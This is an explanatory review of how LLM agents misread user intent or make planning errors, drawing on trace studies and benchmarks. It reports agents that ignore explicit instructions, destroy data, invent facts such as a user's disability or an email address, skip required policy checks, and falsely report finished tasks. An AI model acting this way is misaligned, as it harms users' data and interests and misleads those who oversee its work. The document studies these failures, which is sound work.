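# Flawed plans and misread intent in language-model agents: finding the errors in reasoning traces

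## What does an agent's trace contain, and what counts as an error in it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works towards a goal over several steps. At each step the model can call a tool, such as a web search, a calendar or a command line, and read the result before continuing. People use agents to repair software, operate computers, answer customers and analyse scientific data. Engineers call the record of one run a trace, though some prefer "trajectory" or "transcript". It contains the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the tools' output. When a run goes wrong, the trace is usually the best available evidence of what happened.

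Agents fail in two ways that look the same in a final score. An agent may misread intent, acting on a wrong interpretation of the request, or it may understand the request well enough but make a logic error in deciding how to carry it out. A logic error is a step that does not follow from what the agent knows, or a plan whose steps lack prerequisites or come in an impossible order.

### The loop and its record

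The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which introduced prompting a model to alternate between written thoughts and actions. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model, so it returns no observation. An action, such as a search, interacts with the outside world and returns an observation. The model writes its next thought with that observation in its context, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

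Researchers write the record of this loop as a sequence of triples. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, a benchmark of 693 agent runs, use the form

τ = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), with uₜ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

where cₜ is the thought at step t, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, add an opening observation o₀ and a goal g. In their version the agent draws its next action from a policy π that depends on the goal and on everything in the trace so far: aₜ₊₁ ∼ π(· | g, o₀, u₁, …, uₜ). The goal sits outside the triples. In practice the agent receives only the wording of a request, and what the user had in mind while typing it appears nowhere in the formula.

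Real traces can be long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 traces, which averaged 28 steps for software engineering, 33 for work at a computer terminal and 10 for bioinformatics, with some reaching 200. Dividing a trace into strict triples of reasoning, action and observation simplifies what current systems do. OpenAI's guide to its GPT-6 model describes asynchronous tool calls, during which the model can keep reasoning or call other tools, so an observation may arrive well after the action that prompted it.

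An agent's trace consists of a reasoning trace, which contains the thoughts, and a log, which contains the actions and their observations. The log records events, such as whether a refund was issued. The reasoning trace is text the model produced along the way, and whether that text reflects what actually drove the action (its faithfulness) is a separate problem. *GroundEval* (2026) therefore grades only the externally observable part of the trace.

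Outsiders often cannot read the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the reasoning is hidden but developers can request a summary. An outside auditor of these systems may therefore have a complete log but only a summary of the reasoning.

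### Grading the result and grading the path

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may write in the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Outcome grading checks for that reservation, while process grading checks the steps the agent took.

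There is a good case for grading outcomes because it is simple, allows comparison across models, and does not penalize an agent for taking an unexpected route. Anthropic found that checks for an exact sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Its guide also urges teams to read transcripts, since a failed score may mean that the grader rejected a good solution. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result, but the test scored the run as a failure. OpenAI's *Trace grading* similarly recommends grading traces to help developers understand why an agent succeeded or failed.

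*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much a grader can miss when it doesn't see an agent's steps. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk whose rules require an eligibility check before any refund. The software pays out even if the agent skips the check, as a real payment system might. An agent can therefore skip it, refund the right sum to an eligible customer, and write the same closing message as it would after a proper run. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs, and 200 of these faults were of kinds that left the closing message unchanged. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) saw only the request and the closing message, and it flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged the original fault-free runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

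The same model flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. The faults were planted in a scripted world, so the perfect score probably won't carry over to messier traces. A judge that reads only the message will still be unable to tell a faulty run from a clean one in those traces, because both give it identical input.

### Three stages at which reasoning can fail

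To say what is wrong with a step, an auditor needs some account of what the agent was doing at that point. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) divides an agent's reasoning into three stages. It uses "hallucination" broadly, and defines a reasoning hallucination as a plan that seems plausible but is logically flawed or unsupported. In the survey's notation, b is the agent's belief state, its internal picture of the situation.

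- **Goal understanding**, I = Understand(b₀, g). Before it starts, the agent infers the user's intention I from the stated goal. An error here is a misinterpretation of what the goal means. The request may be incomplete or ambiguous, or the agent may fail to follow a clear instruction or lose track of a long one.
- **Intention decomposition**, Iₜ = Decompose(bₜ, I). The agent splits the intention into sub-goals, in advance or as it goes. An error here produces irrelevant or infeasible sub-goals, often because the agent has not worked out which of them depend on which. It may omit a necessary sub-goal, add a needless one or put them in the wrong order.
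- **Planning generation**, pₜ = Plan(bₜ, Iₜ). The agent turns each sub-goal into a concrete plan. An error here comes from misinterpreting or misapplying the information that the plan rests on, for example by confusing cause and effect or by overrating what the agent knows.

Lin and colleagues illustrate each stage. An agent asked for a restaurant suitable for dining with elders misunderstands the goal and recommends one that specialises in very spicy crayfish. Asked to plan a picnic for ten with at most 500 yuan for food, it makes "choose a venue" and "buy food" its only sub-goals and leaves out adding up the cost. When choosing the venue, it picks a lawn that is open all day, treating its opening hours as proof that picnics are allowed.

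An auditor has to know or guess what the user wanted for the elders before calling the choice of restaurant an error. The lawn error is easier to identify, because the auditor only has to notice that "open" does not imply "picnics allowed".

### A worked example

In the following invented run, a user writes to an office agent: "Move Thursday's meeting with Ana to our next free afternoon; don't touch client meetings."

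| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Our next free afternoon" means my user's next free afternoon. | Open the user's calendar, and no other | The meeting with Ana is on Thursday at 14:00 |
| 2 | Friday comes next. Client meetings must stay where they are. | Search Friday for client events | No results |
| 3 | Friday afternoon is free. | None | None |
| 4 | The meeting can go there. | Move the meeting to Friday at 14:00 | Calendar updated |
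| 5 | The task is complete. | Report that the meeting is now on the next free afternoon | None |

Step 3 is invalid, as a reader can see from the table alone. The agent knows that Friday holds no client events, and concludes that Friday afternoon holds no events at all. A dentist's appointment or a staff meeting would be consistent with the search result and would make the conclusion false. Even if Friday turns out to be empty, the inference is still invalid, and the agent has merely guessed right. The error seems to come from the last clause of the request, which limits what the agent may move, but which the agent has used to test whether an afternoon is free. Like the error in the picnic lawn example, this is an error of planning generation.

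No observation contradicts step 1, however, and opening a single calendar is sensible given that reading of "our". Most readers would take "our" to mean the user and Ana, and a careful auditor would mark the step as doubtful. But some people write "our" about a diary they keep on behalf of an office, and for such a user step 1 would be correct. The step is wrong only because this user meant something else, so an auditor has to establish the error by comparing the trace with something outside it, such as the user's answer or a written statement of what the user wanted.

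Correcting one of the two errors doesn't correct the other. If the agent searches for every kind of event on Friday, it will find the dentist's appointment, but it still won't learn that Ana is on a train.

The example also shows that an auditor can't always identify the error from the log of actions and observations alone. Suppose the agent had thought at step 1, "I need an afternoon when both of them are free", but had still opened only the user's calendar. Every action and observation would be identical, but the error would now be a missing sub-goal (check Ana's calendar), which belongs to intention decomposition. It would also be visible in the trace, because the agent recognized that both people had to be free but never checked Ana's calendar.

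Published definitions of an error would differ on which steps in this run count. Duan and colleagues take theirs from the literature on dependable computing, where an error is an incorrect state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from the service required. They count misinterpreted requirements as errors, so both step 1 and step 3 qualify. Rahman and colleagues require that the step be a decision the agent commits to, that it be wrong on the evidence available at that point and not merely in hindsight, and that it lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. Step 3 easily meets the second condition, but whether it meets the third arguably depends on whether Friday was in fact free. Liu and colleagues look for a responsible step only when the final answer is wrong, so they would find no error in a run that reached the right answer by luck.

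### Harmless, corrected and spreading errors

If the user and Ana both happen to be free on Friday afternoon, the two errors do no harm and an outcome grader passes the run. If the calendar software returns a warning about a clash after step 4, the agent has a chance to correct step 3. If there is no warning, the agent may go on to book a room and send Ana an invitation, which would both be reasonable steps if its false belief were true.

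Agents repair many of their own errors. Duan and colleagues labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without outside help. The agents fixed 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the longest took 78. One web agent, searching for a flight, typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed a step later and went back to the airline's site. In 172 cases, the agent fixed the error without any visible sign of having recognised it.

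An agent can fix an error and still fail the task. Rahman and colleagues counted a recovery only when the agent went on to solve the whole task, which happened in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. Recovery varied widely by environment. Software-engineering agents recovered 72% of the time, since a failing test exposes a bad edit, while agents at a terminal recovered 19% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven.

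Uncorrected errors tend to lead to more errors. In a run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent wrongly defines three regions in its first step, passes the wrong definitions to a Python tool and ends with a wrong answer. Across whole traces in software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In 84.1% of failed runs in those two domains, the last step looked correct by itself, as step 5 does in the calendar example. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "false success" for cases where an agent reports completing a task that it has not completed.

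The jump from 3% to 40% probably overstates how much one error causes the next. Hard tasks produce more errors of every kind, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that task difficulty may explain part of such associations. It also cites stronger evidence that errors lead to further errors. In one experiment, a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. In another study, which controlled for model and task, a tool call that strayed from the standard solution was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would stray too.

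The same paper offers a simple model in which, at each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. If r and b stay constant and the run goes on long enough, a contaminated run recovers before it fails with probability r/(r + b). With invented values of r = 0.3 and b = 0.1, this probability is 75%, and halving r lowers it to 60%.

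A run can also succeed even if its flawed reasoning was never corrected. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the ways: the model may have memorised the answer, relied on a spurious correlation, or made errors that cancelled out. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes an agent with a perfect task score and a process score of 0.38, which spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it found the answer by chance.

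How common this is depends on what one counts. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with shares from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Their measure picks up disorder, such as blind retries, undone progress and missing verification, so it could miss a tidy run with one invalid inference, like the calendar run. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) looked for broken procedures in simulated customer service, such as skipped policy checks and invented communications, and found them in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*.

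## How do agents misread what users want, and how often?

In the calendar example, the agent decided what "our next free afternoon" meant before its first action, and nothing it observed later showed that it had picked the wrong meaning. Researchers study misreadings like this in two ways. Some read logs of real sessions and look for places where the user objected. Others take a request that works, remove something the agent needs to know, and count how often the agent asks for it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the largest study of the first kind, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents.

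### Four routes to a misreading

Agents most often misread what users want when a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to know. The agent then fills the gap with a plausible guess. For example, a developer building a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page, and described it as pagination. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. Infinite scroll was a reasonable reading of the request, and only the follow-up question showed that it was wrong.

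An agent can also stop following an instruction given earlier in the session. Tang and colleagues found agents going back to an earlier visual style, or deleting something the developer had asked them to keep. In other cases, agents follow their usual habits instead of the developer's request. When developers asked for minimal code, agents added extra checks on data that had already been validated, and some agents refused to call a model the developer had named because their knowledge of available models was out of date.

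The fourth way agents misread users is by treating a question as an order. One developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed the developer didn't want landscape and changed the document to 4:3, which it wrongly called portrait. The developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape, so someone had to undo the change, and the question was still unanswered. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a user whose agent started rewriting a text when the user wanted only recommendations.

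### Misreading a request and disobeying it

An agent can understand a request and still not follow it, so Tang and colleagues separate "misread developer intent" from "developer constraint violation". Some developers told their agent to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval. That instruction is hard to misread, but the agent kept marking tasks as done without approval, even after several reminders.

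A clearer request would have prevented the infinite scroll, but it would do little to correct an agent that ignores clear requests.

Misreading is harder to distinguish from disobedience when an agent loses an instruction or follows a habit instead. An agent that deletes a file it should have kept may have lost the instruction, or may have had it in view and ignored it. The reasoning trace would help if it is faithful. An agent that writes "the user wants to keep this file" and then deletes it has not misread anything. Chat logs often lack that reasoning. Tang and colleagues treat lost context and overriding habits as causes that can lie behind more than one kind of error. They label an error as plain disobedience only when the agent failed to follow a clear instruction and no more specific reason applies.

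Even the study's featured example of a constraint violation is debatable. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent made a change to the cloud configuration that replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed its data. According to the study, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. The agent then prepared changes that would have deleted the store again. An auditor could reasonably call the first deletion a misreading and the planned second one disobedience.

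### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026 and come from 1,639 public code repositories. Developers exported 14,789 of the sessions with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 come from an early release of a collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). About 60% of the sessions took place in an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with the agent built in, and the rest at the command line.

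Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for all three passes over the data. In the first pass, the model read each session whole, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only to someone who has read the instruction in turn 3. It wrote one record per breakdown, with quotations and turn numbers. They instructed it to include only breakdowns that the developer had corrected or complained about. The first pass produced 29,896 records.

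Many of the first-pass records were wrong. The researchers read 100 by hand and found that the model had flagged behaviour it judged to be bad even where the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. It had also faulted agents over things the log could not show, such as edits that may have happened outside the chat. The second pass therefore checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and it kept 16,118 records (53.9%). Claims about work the agent might have done outside the log made up 35.68% of the rejected records.

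Two experts then checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval, 89% to 96%). To test for omissions, annotators rated 30 sessions from 0 (valid episodes missed) to 2 (all captured), and the average was 1.77. The detailed instructions for the second pass seem to have mattered a great deal. With a shorter prompt, the model kept more records, and 27 of the 30 extra records that the researchers sampled were false. Without such a filter, an LLM judge that reads sessions for misread intent would apparently flag nearly one unsupported case for every supported one.

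In the third pass, the model labelled each episode's form, cause, consequences and resolution. Misread intent appeared in 26.95% of episodes, or about 4,300 cases. Only constraint violations were more common, at 38.33%, and an episode could have both labels. The model attributed 44.10% of the misreadings to an underspecified request. That figure is approximate, because the model's cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels only 72% of the time, and the two experts had agreed on only 65% of causes before discussing them.

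The other causes of misreading are rarer or harder to count. Across all episodes, including those with no misreading, lost context accounted for 4.30% of causes and overriding defaults for 2.44%. Cases where an agent takes a question as an order have no separate label and fall mostly under "self-initiated overreach", which made up 10.20% of episodes. Of those overreach episodes, 39.29% also counted as misreadings.

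Developers objected to errors of any kind 0.132 times per turn in IDE sessions and 0.051 times per turn at the command line. Misreadings made up 28.39% of IDE episodes and 24.31% of command-line episodes, or roughly four misreadings per 100 turns in an IDE and one per 100 at the command line. The difference doesn't show that command-line agents understand people better, because the two groups used different agents for different work. Developers also tend to collaborate closely in an IDE but delegate broader tasks at the command line, where they may see less of what the agent does.

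From February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of all developer objections fell by about 0.8 per 100 turns each month. The share of those objections that concerned misreadings also fell overall, but it rose slightly within both IDE and command-line sessions, and neither rise was statistically significant. The overall fall in share therefore probably reflects the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreadings make up a smaller part of the total. There is no good evidence that misreadings fell faster than other errors. Constraint violations grew as a share of objections in both settings.

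The log shows a resolution for only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. Of these, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer pushed back and 2.99% on its own, while the developer took over in the remaining 5.52%. These figures again cover all kinds of error. The self-correction rate is much lower than that reported by Duan and colleagues, whose agents repaired about half of their errors without help. Part of the gap arises because an episode is counted only if the developer objects, which excludes errors the agent corrects before the developer comments.

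A misreading may also be harder for an agent to notice than other mistakes, since nothing in the environment signals it. The command line returns an error when a command is malformed, and agents corrected 20.21% of the resolved errors of this kind without being prompted. An agent gets no such message when it builds infinite scroll for a user who wanted page numbers.

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. But developers caught these errors because they were watching.

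The study's main weakness is that it counts only errors that developers objected to in writing. It misses cases where a developer quietly edited the result, gave up on the session, or never noticed the problem. The data also come from people who chose to publish their sessions. The study may also count some changes of mind as errors, since developers often revise what they want once they see what the agent has made. The 26.95% is a share of visible complaints, so it can't be converted into the chance that an agent will misread a given request.

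### Other complaints from real use

The measured rate of user objections depends heavily on what counts as an objection. The SWE-chat collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. In its Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. That is about nine times the command-line rate in the study by Tang and colleagues, which draws partly on the same source. Baumann and colleagues count every prompt in which a user corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports a failure, while Tang and colleagues combine each dispute into one episode and discard episodes without firm evidence. A prompt such as "It still crashes" therefore counts as pushback for Baumann and colleagues, even though the agent may have understood the request.

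Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, but many turns need no question. An LLM judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that the two most common problems were agents doing work unrelated to the request and users ending the session before the agent had delivered anything useful.

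Reddit posts cover a wider range of complaints but are a worse basis for counting them. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight communities interested in AI agents and used an LLM to find 4,367 that described a failure. They sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories. Violating an explicit instruction made up 13.0% of the failures, and departing from an expected course, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5%. The study has no category for misread intent, but misreadings are probably spread over several others, including work outside the task (7.5%), unexpected plans (1.8%) and advice turned into action (0.8%).

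The researchers don't treat these shares as frequencies, and a follow-up survey supports this. They gave 73 experienced users short scenarios of each failure and asked whether it had happened to them. The failures' ranking on Reddit had essentially no correlation (0.03) with their ranking by how many participants had experienced them. Unprompted recall was also unreliable, since participants had recalled only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure before seeing the scenarios.

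The participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. If they are right, studies that rely on complaints will tend to miss the most serious errors.

### What agents do when the request leaves something out

Benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know what the imaginary user wanted. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, a benchmark for what it calls blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. It has 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, and 30 of them involve ambiguity. In one, the user asks the agent to run a file-tidying script that should be in the current folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose by name without looking inside, and the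 script they ran deleted every file. In other tasks, agents invented email addresses or the amount of a money transfer, and one assumed that the user was a disabled citizen because that lowered the tax bill.

Across nine models, agents showed the intention to act on such guesses in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and did act on them in 42.6%. Rates of intention ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. An LLM judge classified the runs, and it agreed with human labels 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the percentages show that capable agents could act on such guesses but don't measure how often they do so at work.

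The agent with two scripts could have found the missing information by opening them, without asking anyone. When the environment doesn't contain the answer, an agent has to ask, guess or stop.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how the wording of a request affects what agents do. Its 69 tasks involve building, releasing and running software, and include deleting an old code branch and restarting a service. Each request has 32 versions, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across the versions of each task, so any change in behaviour has to come from the wording.

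An unclear target did the most harm. When the request named one exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", 8.6% of such runs were safe successes, and the agent acted on the wrong object in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action did less harm, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

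Agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and the software around it. Most of the models were small, and the researchers had switched off the confirmations that such tools can require.

Newer models also guess when a task is unclear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AM-Bench* from 48 tasks, making either the goal, the context or the constraints of each one ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (the programs that supply a model's context and run its tools), with 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as completed if it produced the required result, and as a success if it also respected the original constraints.

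| What the request lacked | Completed | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

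With the constraints missing, agents broke a rule every time but finished as many tasks as before, so a completion score would not reveal the violations. This scoring is harsh, since agents could not have known some of the rules, but it reflects what a user would experience after forgetting to write a rule down.

Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered them, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. If C is 1 for a run that asked and 0 for one that did not, J is the run's actual success and F is the average success of the same system with the full request, the estimate is

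J′ = (1 − C)J + CF.

Runs where the agent asked are given the result they would probably have had with complete information, and runs where it guessed keep their actual result. The last column of the table shows the adjusted results. Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, and hardly at all when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints.

Leaving a detail out may be safer than being vague about it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas leaving the detail out sometimes prompted a question. The table shows a similar pattern for goals: success was lower when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but higher once the estimate includes answers to the agents' questions.

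### When a question is worth its cost

An agent can ask the user instead of guessing, but Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks: the user has to switch attention, the work stops until an answer arrives, and repeated questions erode trust. Ideally, an agent asks when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. In a hypothetical case where a question takes one minute of the user's time and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a one-in-sixty chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would erase a production database, the agent should ask even when the chance of error is far smaller.

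Agents in the tests by Ji and colleagues asked the user more often as the target became less certain, but the possible damage made almost no difference: they acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach shared or production systems. The researchers suggest that a missing target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while the risk of damage alone does not.

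The harness also affected how often models asked questions. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and in 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode. Across all the combinations, the share of runs with a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%.

Pu and colleagues measured whether questions were worth asking. They removed one or two pieces of information from existing tasks, ran agents on the results, and sorted the 285 variants they kept by outcome. Agents always failed some variants without the missing information, but reliably inferred it in others, where a question would have wasted the user's time. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the originals, 60.5% of the variants with one piece missing, and 38.7% of those with two missing. Letting it question a simulated user raised those two rates by 13.2 and 41.9 points. The researchers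 also divided the gain by the number of questions, and found that GPT-5.2 asked too many and Gemini models too few.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put the cost of excess questions into the score itself. Their 300 programming and database tasks each contain several gaps or contradictions, which the agent can resolve only by asking a simulated colleague. Precision P is the share of its questions that address a real gap, recall R is the share of gaps it asks about, and the score is

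Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its F1 score is only 14.5%.

Most of the gaps in the database tasks became apparent only during the work, so asking everything at the start would not have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task.

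In the original April 2026 tests for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, agents did badly when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, after asking about fewer than a quarter of the missing details. Newer models do far better. In a later ranking across both of the benchmark's task types, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67%, Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.33% and GPT-5.4 has 9.67%.

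Some of the gain may come from changes in how Scale ran the tests, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking but 24% in the older text beside it, but most of the improvement must be real. However, these agents are told to consult a colleague when they get stuck, an instruction many users never give. The ranking also appears to show tasks solved rather than Ask-F1, so it doesn't show how many questions the top agents needed.

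Two other benchmarks suggest that asking at the right moment remains difficult. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained with its method to ask for clarification did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Methods that asked equally often could differ considerably in how well they judged whether to ask. The best system in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) succeeded on 48.6% of the 516 tasks, which also include impossible requests and actions that need approval.

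Users may mind unnecessary questions less than designers fear. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated the severity of needless requests for permission or input at 1.93 out of 5 on average, among the lowest of the 23 failures. On Reddit, 276 complaints were about agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 81 were about agents asking when they should have carried on. But the survey's short scenarios probably understate how tiresome repeated interruptions become. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which the company connects with fatigue. Users who approve prompts by reflex are unlikely to notice when one reveals that the agent has misread their intent.

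## How do agents' plans go logically wrong, and how often?

An agent can interpret the user's goal correctly and still plan badly. To study planning errors separately, researchers state the goal in full, which leaves little to misread, and check whether the agent's plan would reach it. The strictest check comes from classical planning, a branch of AI research that defines exactly what makes a plan valid.

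### What makes a plan valid

Classical planning treats the state of the world as a set of facts. An action a has preconditions, pre(a), which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out. It also has effects: the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). Carrying out a in a state s removes the deleted facts and puts in the new ones:

γ(s, a) = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which exists only if pre(a) ⊆ s.

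A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ. Starting from an initial state s₀, each action produces the next state, sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The plan is valid if

pre(aₜ) ⊆ sₜ₋₁ for every t from 1 to n, and G ⊆ sₙ,

where G is the set of facts that make up the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, call a plan executable if it meets the first condition and valid only if it meets both. A plan can therefore fail because one of its actions is impossible at that point, or because every action works and the goal is still missing at the end.

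Suppose a truck and a package are both in Lyon, and the package has to get to Paris. An agent proposes three actions:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive the truck from Lyon to Paris | Truck in Lyon | Truck in Lyon, package in Lyon |
| 2 | Load the package in Lyon | Truck in Lyon, package in Lyon | Truck in Paris, package in Lyon |
| 3 | Unload the package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in truck | Never reached |

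Step 2 fails because it requires the truck to be in Lyon, and after step 1 the truck is no longer there. The same three actions form a valid plan in the order load, drive, unload. Every action is necessary and looks sensible by itself, so a reader has to track the truck's location to notice the mistake.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the available actions, the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called VAL can then simulate a plan to check that each action's preconditions are met and that the final state satisfies the goal (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). VAL takes the goal as given, so it can expose a logic error but not a misread intent. If the user wanted the package in Nice but the PDDL goal was Paris, VAL would accept a plan that delivers it to Paris.

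### PlanBench and its successors

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) applied this kind of test to language models. Most claims about the models' planning had relied on common-sense tasks, which a model might solve by recalling how people usually do things. PlanBench instead uses the kinds of problems found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In one, Blocksworld, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, holding one block at a time and lifting only blocks with nothing on top. The best models of the time performed poorly on many of the abilities tested, including writing a plan.

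At least one recent model solves almost every problem in PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, on its own, solved between 96.8% and 99.2% of the problems in each of four PlanBench sets. GPT-5.4 solved between 7.3% and 49.3% on its own, but between 90% and 100% when it translated the problems into PDDL and a conventional planning program searched for the solutions.

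GPT-5.4's unaided scores are hard to trust, because the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets. A difference in settings, such as how much the model reasoned before answering, may explain the discrepancy. The scoring was also less exact than VAL's, because an LLM judge compared each plan with one reference solution. When the judge graded the same unaided GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates varied by 6 to 10 points.

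PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are also small, with at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) generated 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

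The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string to see how much the models relied on familiar words. The number of tasks solved fell to 152 for GPT-5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its reasoning, Gemini still recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains, so it may have drawn on memory there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than before.

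Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 original tasks. It was weakest in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in Rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 tasks while the conventional planners solved 28 to 34.

A success rate doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. ACPBench-Hard, the problem set used in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), tests the parts separately, with 130 questions for each of eight skills, such as deciding whether an action is possible, working out the state it produces, and checking a finished plan.

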